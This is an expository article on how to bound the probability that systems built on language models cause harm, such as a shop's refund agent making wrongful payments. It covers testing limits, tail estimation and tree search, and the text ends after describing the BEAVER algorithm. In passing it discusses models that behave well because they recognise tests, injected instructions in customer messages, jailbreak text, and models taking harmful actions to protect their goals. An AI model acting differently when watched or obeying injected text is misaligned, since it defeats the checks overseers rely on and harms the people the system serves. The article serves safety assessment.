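# Probabilistic safety bounds for systems containing language models

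## What a bound on the probability of harm states

A safety bound is a statement that a system causes a defined harm with at most a stated probability. Engineers of reactors and aircraft have used such statements for decades. British regulators licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor on the claim that its protection software fails on at most one demand in a thousand (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011, *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*). Some flight-critical systems in airliners face a much stricter and more controversial requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion per hour. Researchers are now trying to derive similar figures for systems in which a language model does part of the work. It is harder to define what the figure refers to in these systems, because a language model can accept and produce almost any text.

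### The model, the agent and the shop

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, write it as a function M from a text of fixed maximum length to a probability distribution over the vocabulary. To produce an answer, a surrounding program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and calls M again, until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit L. The probability of a whole answer y₁ … y_L to a prompt x is therefore a product:

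P(y₁ … y_L | x) = M(x)[y₁] × M(x y₁)[y₂] × … × M(x y₁ … y_(L−1))[y_L]

Here M(x)[y₁] is the probability that the model assigns to the token y₁ after the text x. Anyone with access to the model can compute the probability of a given answer. Computing it for every answer is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 128 tokens per answer allow about 10^640 answers.

A language model's text can pay a refund or delete a file only if a program acts on it, so safety claims usually concern the whole system: the model, the program around it, its tools, its users and whatever it acts on. In an agent, the program sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as a database query. The model returns text that names a tool and its arguments, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input, and the cycle repeats. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in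 *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, call this closed-loop execution, because the model's output changes the world and therefore its later input. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of agents' plans and found no system that gives a formally grounded guarantee for a whole task.

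From here on, the example is a shop's refund assistant. The shop receives 1,000,000 customer messages a year and has written rules on who gets money back. The harm event is a payment that those rules do not allow.

Version A is an agent that reads the mail, queries customer and order records, writes replies and makes payments. One message may lead to two tool calls and another to twenty. A customer's message enters the same stream of text as the shop's instructions, so a sentence in the message that looks like an instruction can change what the model produces next.

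In version B, a fixed program does nearly everything. It looks up the order, puts the customer's message and the refund rules into a prompt, and has the model return one of three labels: "refund", "no refund" or "person". If the label is "refund", the program returns the recorded price to the card used for the order, at most once per order. "No refund" triggers a standard letter, and "person" puts the message in an employee's queue. The model writes no replies, chooses no amounts and cannot query anything. It is a confined model, meaning a language model that only performs a narrow task with listed inputs and outputs, while ordinary code does the rest. A later section calculates the benefit of this design.

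### Unit, event and source of chance

In symbols, a safety bound looks like this:

P(harm event) ≤ ε

A bound on the probability of harm has no meaning without further definitions. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) notes that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to be explicit. For a system containing a language model, the claim has to name the unit, the event and what varies from one trial to the next.

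A bound on the probability of harm may be stated per answer, task, hour or year. An event that is very rare per message can still be nearly certain to happen at least once in a year of a million messages, so a shop that quotes the per-message figure to an insurer who wants the yearly one misleads him, even if the figure is correct. The choice of unit matters just as much in published results. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reports a harmful fraction per resolved run, where a run counts as resolved if it ends in the harmful action or in a refusal. If 10 runs out of 100 end in harm, 10 in refusal and 80 in neither, the rate is 10% per run and 50% per resolved run. Test scenarios with no resolved runs have no defined fraction and are excluded, which removes 25 of 94 in one of the paper's environments. A bound on one rate is not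 a bound on the other, though both rates are legitimate and the paper gives the formula that relates them.

Work on language models involves three sources of chance, and authors often hold one or two of them fixed without much comment.

The first is token sampling, which can produce two different answers to the same message. Nazeri and colleagues study only this. They hold one prompt fixed and ask how likely a randomly drawn answer is to be harmful. That probability depends on the sampling settings as much as on the model. If the program also fixes the random seed (the number from which a computer generates its "random" draws), the model becomes an ordinary function, as Halvar Flake's blog post *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* (ADD / XOR / ROL, 2025) points out. The probability of harm on a given prompt is then either 0 or 1.

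Inputs also vary, and a bound for one customer's message does not cover any other message. Flake adds that for every undesirable output of moderate length, one can pick a context that maximizes its probability. A bound over ordinary customer messages therefore does not cover messages written to elicit such an output. Some work accounts for both sampling and varying inputs. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) call a prompt risky if the probability of a violating answer exceeds a chosen threshold, and they measure the share of prompts that are risky. They report with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in their distribution are risky, for every model and task they tried. Interpreting this result requires knowing the threshold for a single prompt, the distribution of prompts, and the confidence level.

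The third source is the environment. For example, a bank's server may time out after a payment has gone through, or an employee may edit an order between the agent's query and its payment. In version A, this source is not independent of the other two, because the model's earlier outputs help determine its later inputs.

Chance in the world is different from ignorance about the system. Bishop and colleagues use the standard terms, calling the first aleatory uncertainty and the second, which lies in our beliefs about the world, epistemic uncertainty. Programs fail systematically, in that what has failed once will fail again under exactly the same circumstances. Bishop and colleagues recall that some software experts once rejected probabilities altogether for this reason. But nobody knows beforehand which circumstances will cause a failure or when they will arise, and a failure probability describes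 this uncertainty. The probability itself is a fixed number that nobody knows exactly, and processing a further million messages will not correct a wrong belief about it unless somebody checks the outcomes.

### Proof, sample or belief

Published bounds differ in how they are justified. A deterministic bound is derived by proof or exhaustive bookkeeping, without random sampling, although the model still draws its tokens at random and the bounded quantity is still a probability. BEAVER, a program by Wadhwa and colleagues, explores possible answers to one prompt and adds up the probability of those that fail its test. Call that sum a, and call the total probability of the unexplored answers u. The unexplored answers might all be harmless or all be harmful, so the true probability of harm lies between a and a + u. (The paper bounds the probability of passing the test instead, which lies between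 1 − a − u and 1 − a.) Deterministic bounds like these are sound, meaning that they are guaranteed to hold if their stated assumptions hold.

To obtain a statistical bound, one draws n independent answers, counts the harmful ones and applies a formula such as the Clopper-Pearson interval of 1934, which Nazeri and colleagues use. The confidence level, say 95%, is a property of this procedure, namely the rate at which it yields a correct interval when repeated on fresh samples. An unlucky sample gives a wrong interval, and one cannot tell from the interval that it is wrong. The next section covers how small an ε a given n can support.

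A Bayesian bound expresses a degree of belief. An assessor starts from a prior, a distribution over possible failure probabilities, and updates it on evidence. The assessor can then say "I am 99% sure that this system fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand", where the 99% applies to the particular system being assessed. But two assessors with different priors can derive different bounds from the same tests. Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, usually make yes-or-no claims. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) looks for ways to express the degree of belief in the top claim as a probability. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, wants to bound the probability of harm from each proposed action in its context. His method searches for a hypothesis about the world that is plausible given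 the data and predicts a high probability of harm from the action. Such bounds need a world model, an explicit model that predicts the consequences of actions, and a later section covers them.

An estimate, unlike an upper bound, can be lower than the true probability of harm. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to find rare harmful answers with fewer samples. The method alters the model so that it produces such answers more often, samples from the altered version, and reweights the results to fit the original. This can give a good estimate of the probability, but a safety claim needs an upper bound.

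A safety claim needs an upper bound on the probability of harm. A lower bound can show that a system is unsafe but never that it is safe. If someone proves that the probability of harm is at least one in ten million, the true value may be one in ten million or one in two. Wadhwa and colleagues make this criticism of the work of Nazeri and colleagues, which bounds violations from only one side. The figures support this criticism. Over four prompts and two fairly small models, with a budget of a thousand tokens per setting, the sound lower bounds of Nazeri and colleagues never exceeded about 1.3 in a million, and many were far smaller. The statistical upper bounds for the same settings ran from 0.038 to 0.284. The word "sound" in the paper's title refers to the lower bounds, and a reader who took 1.3 in a million as the risk could underestimate it by five orders of magnitude.

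A lower bound on the probability of harm shows that a system fails a safety requirement only if the bound exceeds the probability the requirement allows. Nazeri and colleagues conclude that the model "cannot be certified for safety" because their search found harmful answers. That follows if the requirement is zero probability of harm, but a lower bound of 10⁻¹⁴ does not show that the model fails a requirement of ε = 10⁻⁶.

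### When an assumption fails

Every bound rests on assumptions. Bishop and colleagues list two for failure-free tests. The first is that the harm test, a program or person that labels an output harmful or harmless (many papers call it an oracle), makes no mistakes. The second is that the test cases occur with the same probabilities as in real use. A shop that tests its assistant on spring mail and deploys it before Christmas violates the second assumption. Such a difference between the inputs in testing and in use is called distribution shift. Bengio worries about a worse form, in which an AI system behaves well because its inputs reveal that it is being tested.

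The cost of such failures has a simple accounting rule. Let A be the event that all the assumptions hold. Harm occurs either together with A or without it, so

P(harm) = P(harm and A) + P(harm and not A) ≤ ε + P(not A)

where ε bounds the probability that harm occurs while the assumptions hold. The last step uses only the fact that harm outside the assumptions cannot be more probable than leaving them. With several assumptions one may add up their separate failure probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. The unit has to be the same throughout.

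When ε is small, the second term dominates. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes this argument for catastrophes such as asteroid impacts. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, the chance that its argument is flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is at the low end of the range given by a statistical model the paper cites, which estimates that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted under close scrutiny. The paper distinguishes flaws in the theory, in the model derived from it, and in the calculation.

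Bishop and colleagues reach the same rule from a Bayesian approach. If all we know about an expert's beliefs is that he is sure with probability 1 − x that the failure probability is at most y, then the smallest failure probability we can safely use in a larger calculation is x + y − xy. The formula is symmetric in the doubt x and the claim y. If the expert is 99% sure of y = 0.0005, the result is about 0.0105, roughly twenty times his claim, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt. To get one in a thousand from a claim of one in ten thousand, he would have to be 99.91% sure.

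The rule is harsh because it treats harm as certain once an assumption fails. Often there is evidence that it is not. Strigini (2025), in slides for a workshop on dependable computing, calls such evidence a backup claim. Even if the primary claim of 10⁻⁷ is wrong, other facts may still support 10⁻⁴. If the primary claim has a 1% chance of being wrong and the backup is beyond doubt, the total is about one in a million, compared with one in a hundred without the backup. In version B, the limit of one payment per order could help support a backup claim, since it holds whatever the model produces, provided the code is correct. It is less clear what the backup would be for version A.

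Whether next year's mail will resemble the test mail is a single fact, true or false for many messages at once, and P(not A) is somebody's degree of belief about it. Adding P(not A) to a deterministic ε therefore gives a number that is also a degree of belief. Bensalem and colleagues explicitly use "guarantee" to mean a bound on a probability under stated assumptions, not a proof that the bad outcome cannot occur.

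### Defining the harm

A bound on the probability of harm presupposes a harm event that someone can recognize. In Flake's view, alignment and safety for language models mean being able to bound the probability of undesirable output, but "we largely fail at describing 'undesirable' except by example". Developers can collect examples and counterexamples and train a model away from the bad ones. To calculate a bound, they also need a specification that states precisely which behaviour counts as safe, including for outputs nobody has seen yet.

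Researchers get around this by using the harm test as the specification. Nazeri and colleagues allow the test to be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. In one of their experiments, the prompt asks for Python packages for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, and an answer counts as harmful if it contains one of three program names. One of the "harmful" answers the search found first insists that such hacking is illegal, then names Scapy as a package for network-related tasks. The test would also count a refusal that mentioned Scapy as harmful, and it would pass working instructions that avoided all three names. The resulting bound is correct, but only as a bound on the probability that an answer contains one of those names. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that their guarantees are relative to the chosen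 test. If the test is a classifier, its errors contribute to P(not A).

A correct translation of the requirement into formal logic would remove the ambiguity. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of the field. On one benchmark, language models translated ordinary language into a formal planning language, and between 24.8% and 34.2% of the translations had the correct meaning, although a single benchmark is weak evidence for a general figure. Bengio lists turning a natural-language safety rule into a random variable, something that can be given a probability, among his open problems. He suggests keeping the ambiguity explicit, as a distribution over several formal readings of the same sentence.

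Harm is comparatively easy to test for in the refund assistant. A short program can check against records whether a payment went to the right card, for the recorded amount and within the return period. But refund rules also contain phrases like "defective on arrival", which the shop can assess only from the customer's word and perhaps a photograph. The practical harm test would then be a trained employee's judgment, and two employees will sometimes disagree. Version A also writes replies to customers. A polite reply that gives a customer a false idea of her rights may well be a harm, and the shop would struggle to specify in advance which replies do this.

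## How small a probability testing can establish

The most direct way to support a safety bound is to run the system on many cases and count the harms. Suppose that a shop runs its refund assistant on n messages and the harm test finds no harmful payment. If the probability of harm per message were ε and the trials were independent, this clean result would have had probability (1 − ε)^n. At 95% confidence, the shop can reject every ε that would have given its clean result a probability of 5% or less:

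(1 − ε)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε). The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small ε the logarithm of 1 − ε is almost exactly −ε. The rule is therefore

n ≈ 3/ε

Showing with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is at most 1% takes 299 trials without a failure. Showing that it is at most one in a thousand, the figure that British regulators accepted for the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear power station, takes about 3,000. For a bound of ε, raising the confidence to 99% increases the number of trials from about 3/ε to about 4.6/ε, while dividing ε by ten multiplies the number by ten.

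### Thirty million clean trials

Version A of the refund assistant, the free agent, handles 1,000,000 messages a year. If the shop tolerates one harmful payment in ten years, ε is 10⁻⁷ per message and the test needs about 30 million trials without a harmful payment, which equals thirty years of the shop's messages. Computers could perhaps generate and run that many cases, but where a refund depends on whether an item was "defective on arrival", an employee has to judge whether the payment was harmful. At one minute per case, judging 30 million cases takes 500,000 hours, or about 280 working years.

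The requirement is also weaker than it sounds, because ε = 10⁻⁷ means an average of one harmful payment in ten years, and the chance of at least one in that time is 63%. For a 95% chance of none, the shop needs ε ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁹, which takes about 580 million clean trials to establish. Running 3,000 trials is feasible, but even if all of them are clean, the result is compatible with a thousand harmful payments a year.

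These bounds assume that the harm test makes no errors. If the test detects only half of the harmful payments, n trials without a detection support a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n. If it wrongly flags one harmless payment in 10,000, it will flag about 3,000 in 30 million harmless trials, and someone has to examine each one before the shop can conclude that none was harmful.

If the test finds some harms, the Clopper-Pearson interval replaces the zero-failure rule. For x harms in n trials, Nazeri and colleagues give its upper end as the p that solves

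Σ_(k=0…x) C(n,k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) = α/2

and its lower end as the p that solves the same equation with the sum running from x to n. C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n, and 1 − α is the confidence level. The upper end is thus the harm probability at which x or fewer harms would have been just improbable enough to reject. For x = 0 the equation gives 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), about 3.7/n at 95% confidence. This exceeds 3/n because the interval divides the permitted 5% of error between its two ends. A safety claim needs only the upper end, so the shop may put the whole 5% there:

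| Harmful payments found in n trials | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Trials needed for 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 78 million |

A shop that finds one harm in 30 million trials can therefore still reach its target by running 17 million more trials without another harm, provided it planned for this in advance and doesn't change the agent. If it repairs the agent, it must restart the count because the repaired agent is a new system.

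The formula also explains why the statistical upper bounds of Nazeri and colleagues were so high. A value of 0.264, which recurs in their results, corresponds to about twelve clean answers, all that their token budget allowed. More general formulas need even more data. One that Zhang and Kang propose for agents, in *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, is Hoeffding's inequality. With confidence 1 − δ, it puts the true rate of harm at no more than the observed rate plus √(ln(2/δ)/2n). It works for any harm score between 0 and 1, but with no harms observed and 95% confidence it takes about 1.8/ε² trials, or 180 trillion for the shop's target.

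### The old argument about ultra-high reliability

Safety engineers discussed this problem for aircraft software in the early 1990s. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, and Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that testing cannot establish that software meets the most extreme reliability requirements. Establishing a rate of no more than one failure in a billion hours takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand machines.

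Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. The first is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers remove faults. Butler and Finelli argued that these models also need too much testing. The second is redundancy. If two separately written programs each fail once in 10,000 demands, both will fail together once in 100 million, provided their failures are independent. To confirm that independence, engineers would have to measure joint failures at that rate, which would take as long as the test they wanted to avoid.

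Littlewood and Strigini put the limit in Bayesian terms. An assessor with no prior knowledge who has seen a system run for some time without failure should give it only about an even chance of surviving as long again. The same result follows for the shop if the assessor starts by treating all values of the harm probability as equally likely. After n clean messages, the probability that the next m are also clean is then (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For m = n this is almost exactly one half, so a clean year gives about even odds of a second clean year and little assurance about the next ten.

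Prior evidence can improve on this, but only if it already supports nearly the whole claim. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, from other evidence, that the harm probability is 10⁻⁷, and then sees 100,000 clean trials. The effect of the trials depends on which harm probability the assessor gave the remaining 10%. If it was 10⁻⁴, the trials practically eliminate that alternative, reducing its probability from 10% to about five in a million. If it was 10⁻⁶, the alternative's probability falls only from 10% to 9.2%, because a system with that harm probability would pass the test nine times out of ten. Tests of feasible length can therefore eliminate bad systems, but they barely distinguish a good system from one that is ten times worse than required.

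For conventional software, assessors can support a figure like the 90% with proofs about parts of the code, inspection, and the record of earlier products of the same kind. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining such evidence raises the level one can validate, but not enough for the ultra-high requirements. The evidence is weaker for version A, because nobody can inspect a language model's parameters the way one inspects a program, and an earlier model's record counts only insofar as the new model resembles it. More of this evidence is available for version B, because some of its limits are in ordinary code.

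### Estimates below the sampling limit

Several groups have tried to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs without waiting for them to appear. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods on three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers. They used eight artificial input distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings or random English words, in which every token is independent of the others. Each method estimated the probability that a random input makes a particular token the model's most likely next token. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, and picked target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They limited each method to 2¹⁶ model calls, about 65,000, so that plain sampling would almost never produce the target.

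Two of the four methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from an altered distribution q under which the target is more common, and weight each hit by p(x)/q(x), the ratio of the input's original probability to its altered one. The resulting estimate is correct on average as long as q can produce every input that leads to the target. One method builds q by shifting the probability of each token separately, according to how much that token tends to raise the target's score. The other makes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high target score, so it can exploit combinations of tokens.

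The other two methods estimate the probability without searching for inputs that produce the target output. Quadratic Logit Decomposition records the model's internal activations on n ordinary inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines every first part with every second part. This turns n samples into n² synthetic ones, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target. The simplest method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then estimates the probability from the curve's tail.

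Importance sampling outperformed the activation methods. The token-by-token version did better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones, while the bell curve barely improved on guessing a constant. Wu and Hilton remain interested in the activation methods because importance sampling must find an example of the failure, and some failures are nearly impossible to find. For example, if a model computes a cryptographic hash, nobody can find an input that produces a given output, but the output's probability is easy to calculate by treating the hash as random. However, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, one of the activation methods, assumes that uncorrelated parts are independent, and the dependence between them may be what matters in a rare failure.

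The absolute accuracy of these estimates is hard to judge. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ turns up about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so even the "true" values are uncertain at the low end. Many estimates were zero, where the error measure is undefined, so Wu and Hilton applied a correction to all estimates, fitted to known probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) argues that this correction requires the same probabilities that an estimator is supposed to provide. A developer testing a real agent doesn't have them. Wu and Hilton also call single-token outputs unrealistic, since the harms people worry about involve long texts and actions in the world.

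Such estimates are useful because testing each request once can miss harmful answers that appear under repeated sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a later paper that studied whole answers, tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. Each model answered every request once, choosing the most likely token at each step, and then 10,000 times with random sampling. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests in the single run and to 74.0% at least once in the 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. A classifier judged whether the answers were harmful, and its errors matter over so many samples. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests that a model always answered safely.

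The paper's method samples from an altered model and reweights the results. Its estimates agreed with those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. But the brute-force check used 10,000 samples per request, so it cannot confirm estimates far below 10⁻⁴. An answer that the altered model almost never produces can also carry a very large weight. If the sample misses that answer, the estimate will be too low, and the error can't be detected from the sample itself.

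*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that does not need access to the model's internals. RareTrap uses another model's vocabulary to turn a vector of random numbers into a prompt, which defines an exact distribution over prompts. It then approaches the rare event in stages. It keeps, say, the 10% of the first batch of prompts with the most severe responses, generates variations of these that are at least as severe, keeps the worst 10% again, and so on. If it takes four cuts to reach a batch in which 30% of the responses pass the final threshold, the estimate is 0.1⁴ × 0.3 = 3 × 10⁻⁵. The number of model calls grows with the number of stages rather than with 1/ε, and Eshra and colleagues report estimates from as few as 200 calls, on ten open models and on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

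Eshra and colleagues measured overlong and endlessly repetitive answers. Both behaviours come in degrees, which the method requires. A refund to the wrong card does not, and if no partly wrong payments lead up to it, the method cannot approach it in stages. The prompts are also strings of tokens that no customer would write. Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities allow comparisons between models but do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in use. They add that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which uses conversations resembling real ones, loses resolution when events become rare enough.

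### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from realistic-looking requests and extrapolate to the number expected in use. For each of m test queries they measure an elicitation probability p, the chance that a random answer to this query shows the unwanted behaviour. Then they convert p to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the share of queries above a high score follows a simple law:

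ln(share) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest test scores. They then set the share to 1/n to find the score to expect from the worst of n queries in use.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the worst message in a hundred has a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing a harmful payment, and the worst in a thousand a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the law it shrinks by another third with every further factor of ten, to 2.7, 1.8, 1.2 and then 0.8. The worst of ten million messages, which is ten years of the shop's mail, would then have a 16% chance of producing a harmful payment. If the first figure had been 10⁻⁵, the same calculation would give 2.3%. Changing one measurement far out in the tail therefore changes the forecast by a factor of seven, and Jones and colleagues warn that their forecasts are sensitive to the particular test set.

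Tests of the method used requests for instructions on making 10 chemical and 9 biological substances. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict how likely the behaviour would be on the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. In most of these experiments, the behaviour was producing one specific harmful sentence, whose probability can be calculated directly. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 powers of ten for a method that fits a curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.3 powers of ten when the method used 1,000 test queries to forecast the probability of at least one harmful answer in the whole deployment.

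This method is useful as a warning system, because a developer who sees the worst elicitation probabilities rising with the number of queries has good reason to delay a release. It is not an adequate basis for a safety bound, because a third of its forecasts of the worst query are too low and it attaches no confidence level to any of them. It also assumes that the law still holds beyond the last data point. Suppose that one message in 100,000 contains a phrase that makes the agent pay every time. A test on 1,000 messages will probably contain no such message, and the ten highest scores will then not reflect the phrase's effect. The experiments of Jones and colleagues extrapolate by a factor of at most 1,000 beyond the test, while going from 1,000 test messages to the shop's ten million requires a factor of 10,000.

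### Certifying a distribution of conversations

Extrapolation can reach smaller probabilities, but without a guarantee. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) seek a guaranteed bound on the probability that a model gives catastrophic help at some point in a conversation, and accept that the probabilities they can establish are larger. Most of their work goes into constructing the distribution of conversations to which the bound applies.

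Wang and colleagues begin with 68 harmful goals from a public benchmark, 28 on chemical and biological weapons and 40 on cybercrime. For each goal, three language models write questions about related people and books, such as Alfred Nobel if the goal involves a bomb, and the researchers keep 100 of these questions. They link two questions if their similarity in meaning, by a standard measure, is between 0.4 and 0.8, so that linked questions are related but not near copies. A conversation is a sequence of five different questions, drawn from one of four distributions. In the first, the questions are random, and each has a 20% chance of being preceded by text designed to defeat the model's safety training. In the second and third, the sequence follows the links, and in one of these it must end on a question close to the harmful goal. The fourth imitates an attacker who adapts, so the next question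 is more likely to be closer to the goal after an answer and further from it after a refusal.

From each distribution they draw 50 conversations, have GPT-4o judge the answers, and compute a 95% Clopper-Pearson confidence interval. Sampling is useful here because the width of the interval does not depend on the number of possible question sequences, and one hundred questions allow about nine billion ordered sequences of five.

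The median intervals over the cybercrime goals ranged from 0–7.1% for Amazon's Nova Premier, under two of the distributions, to 72.1–93.5% for DeepSeek-R1, under random questions with the added attack text. Claude Sonnet 4 had 0.1–10.6% on chemical and biological goals under all four distributions, but 19.5–46.7% on cybercrime under the two most effective ones. The high lower bounds show that these models fail any reasonable requirement on such conversations. The upper bounds cannot show that a model meets one, because with 50 samples the upper bound is 7.1% even when no conversation is harmful, and 10.6% when one is. Wang and colleagues chose 50 because the interval hardly narrowed beyond that in their experiment, but the model they tested there failed more than half the time. When the probability of failure is small, the upper bound depends heavily on the number of samples.

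Each interval applies to one model, one goal and one way of generating conversations, as judged by GPT-4o. For example, the cybercrime interval for gpt-oss-120b was 8.6–31.4% with random questions and 31.8–60.7% with the adaptive attacker. Six models, 68 goals and four distributions give 1,632 intervals, and at 95% confidence up to about 80 of them may be wrong, so the medians are more reliable than any single interval.

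### When test and use differ

A bound obtained by sampling requires trials that are independent and resemble real use. If the shop makes 30 million test messages by rewording 10,000 real ones, its trials are not independent, because variants of one complaint will tend to succeed or fail together. Version A handles a message in several steps, each depending on the last, so a trial has to be the whole message rather than a single step. Some methods require only exchangeability, the weaker condition that the order of the cases carries no information. Zhang and Kang use one such method, conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from past cases so that the next case exceeds it with at most a chosen probability. It also assumes that past and future cases come from the same source, and Zhang and Kang acknowledge that the guarantee fails under distribution shift.

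How badly the bound fails depends on how the messages in use differ from those in the test. If no message is more than k times as likely in use as it was in the test, the probability of harm can be at most k times as high, and a bound of 10⁻⁷ becomes k × 10⁻⁷. If complaints double at Christmas, for example, the bound at most doubles, which the shop could tolerate. But k has no limit for kinds of message that the test never contained. If one message in 10,000 is of such a kind, say an enquiry about a product recall, the test cannot rule out that all of these messages end in harmful payments. The bound is then about 10⁻⁴, a thousand times the original figure. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries represent future ones, and suggest building test sets from earlier use or from small trial releases, but they did not study shifts of this kind.

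Customers can also cause the shift on purpose. Even if the bound over ordinary mail is 10⁻⁷, some message could produce a wrongful refund every time, as long as it makes up no more than one in ten million messages. If a customer finds that message and posts it on a forum, it may become much more common and the bound would no longer apply. Finding it may not take much skill. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, even rewordings without hostile intent changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Customers can also send the same message repeatedly. If it has a one in a thousand chance of working on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of working at least once in a thousand attempts. The adaptive distribution of Wang and colleagues covers only attackers who follow its rule, and real attackers may not.

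Changes to the system are easier to see, but they call for new trials. A new model version, a revised prompt or a different sampling temperature makes a different system, to which the old trials do not strictly apply. In one example from Nazeri and colleagues, the same model on the same prompt gave no harmful answers at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0. If the supplier replaces the model behind version A every three months, the shop needs 120 million clean trials a year to keep its bound current, compared with a million real messages. It could carry over evidence from the old version if it judged the new one to be no worse, but for rare failures that judgment is as hard to test as the bound itself.

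The hardest case is the one that worries Bengio, a model that behaves well because it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Sorting transcripts on request does not show that a model acts on the difference, and the models in that experiment are now more than a year old. But the zero-failure rule gives no protection against a model that does act on it. If the model recognises every trial as a test and is always harmless in tests, the results support no bound on harm in real use. If it recognises 99% of them, only 300,000 of 30 million clean trials carry information, and they support a bound of 10⁻⁵ at best.

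Wu and Hilton propose testing on a very wide distribution that gives some probability to every input the system could meet in use, and estimating how often the model does something catastrophic on inputs drawn from it. But if this distribution makes each real message a thousandth as likely as it is in use, bounding the probability of catastrophe at 10⁻⁷ in use requires a bound of 10⁻¹⁰ in the test. That takes either 30 billion trials without a catastrophe or an estimator that is accurate at probabilities too small for anyone to check.

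The shop could instead let version A process its real mail for a year while employees make the actual payments. Using real messages would remove one clue that the model is being tested, but the payment tool's responses would still have to be simulated. If version A made no wrong proposals that year, the result would support an upper bound of three in a million, or three harmful payments a year, for that year's mail and that version of the model.

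## Calculating the probability of a harmful answer from the model itself

Testers who only sample answers from a language model ignore the token probabilities that the model computes. Anyone with access to them can add up the probabilities of harmful answers without sampling those answers. An answer with a probability of 10⁻¹² will almost certainly not turn up in any feasible test, but its probability takes no longer to calculate than that of a common answer of the same length.

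### The tree of possible answers

The possible answers to a fixed prompt form a tree. Its root is the empty answer, and each branch adds one token. A path ends at the end marker or at the length limit. The probability of any point in the tree is the product of the token probabilities along the path to it. If the first token has probability 0.6 and the second, given the first, has probability 0.5, the probabilities of all answers that begin with these two tokens sum to 0.3. One call to the model gives the probabilities of all the branches that leave a single point.

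The probability of harm is the sum over all harmful endpoints, of which there are far too many to visit. BEAVER, which Wadhwa and colleagues published in December 2025 and have since revised, explores part of the tree as follows:

1. Start with the root as the only unresolved leaf. Its probability is 1.
2. Pick the unresolved leaf with the highest probability.
3. If it is an unfinished answer, call the model once and replace the leaf with its continuations, whose probabilities add up to that of the leaf.
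4. If it is a complete answer, run the harm test and add its probability to the harmful or the harmless total.
5. Stop when no unresolved leaf has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or when the budget of model calls runs out.

At any moment, the harmful total a, the harmless total s and the unresolved probability u add up to 1, so

a ≤ P(harm) ≤ a + u = 1 − s

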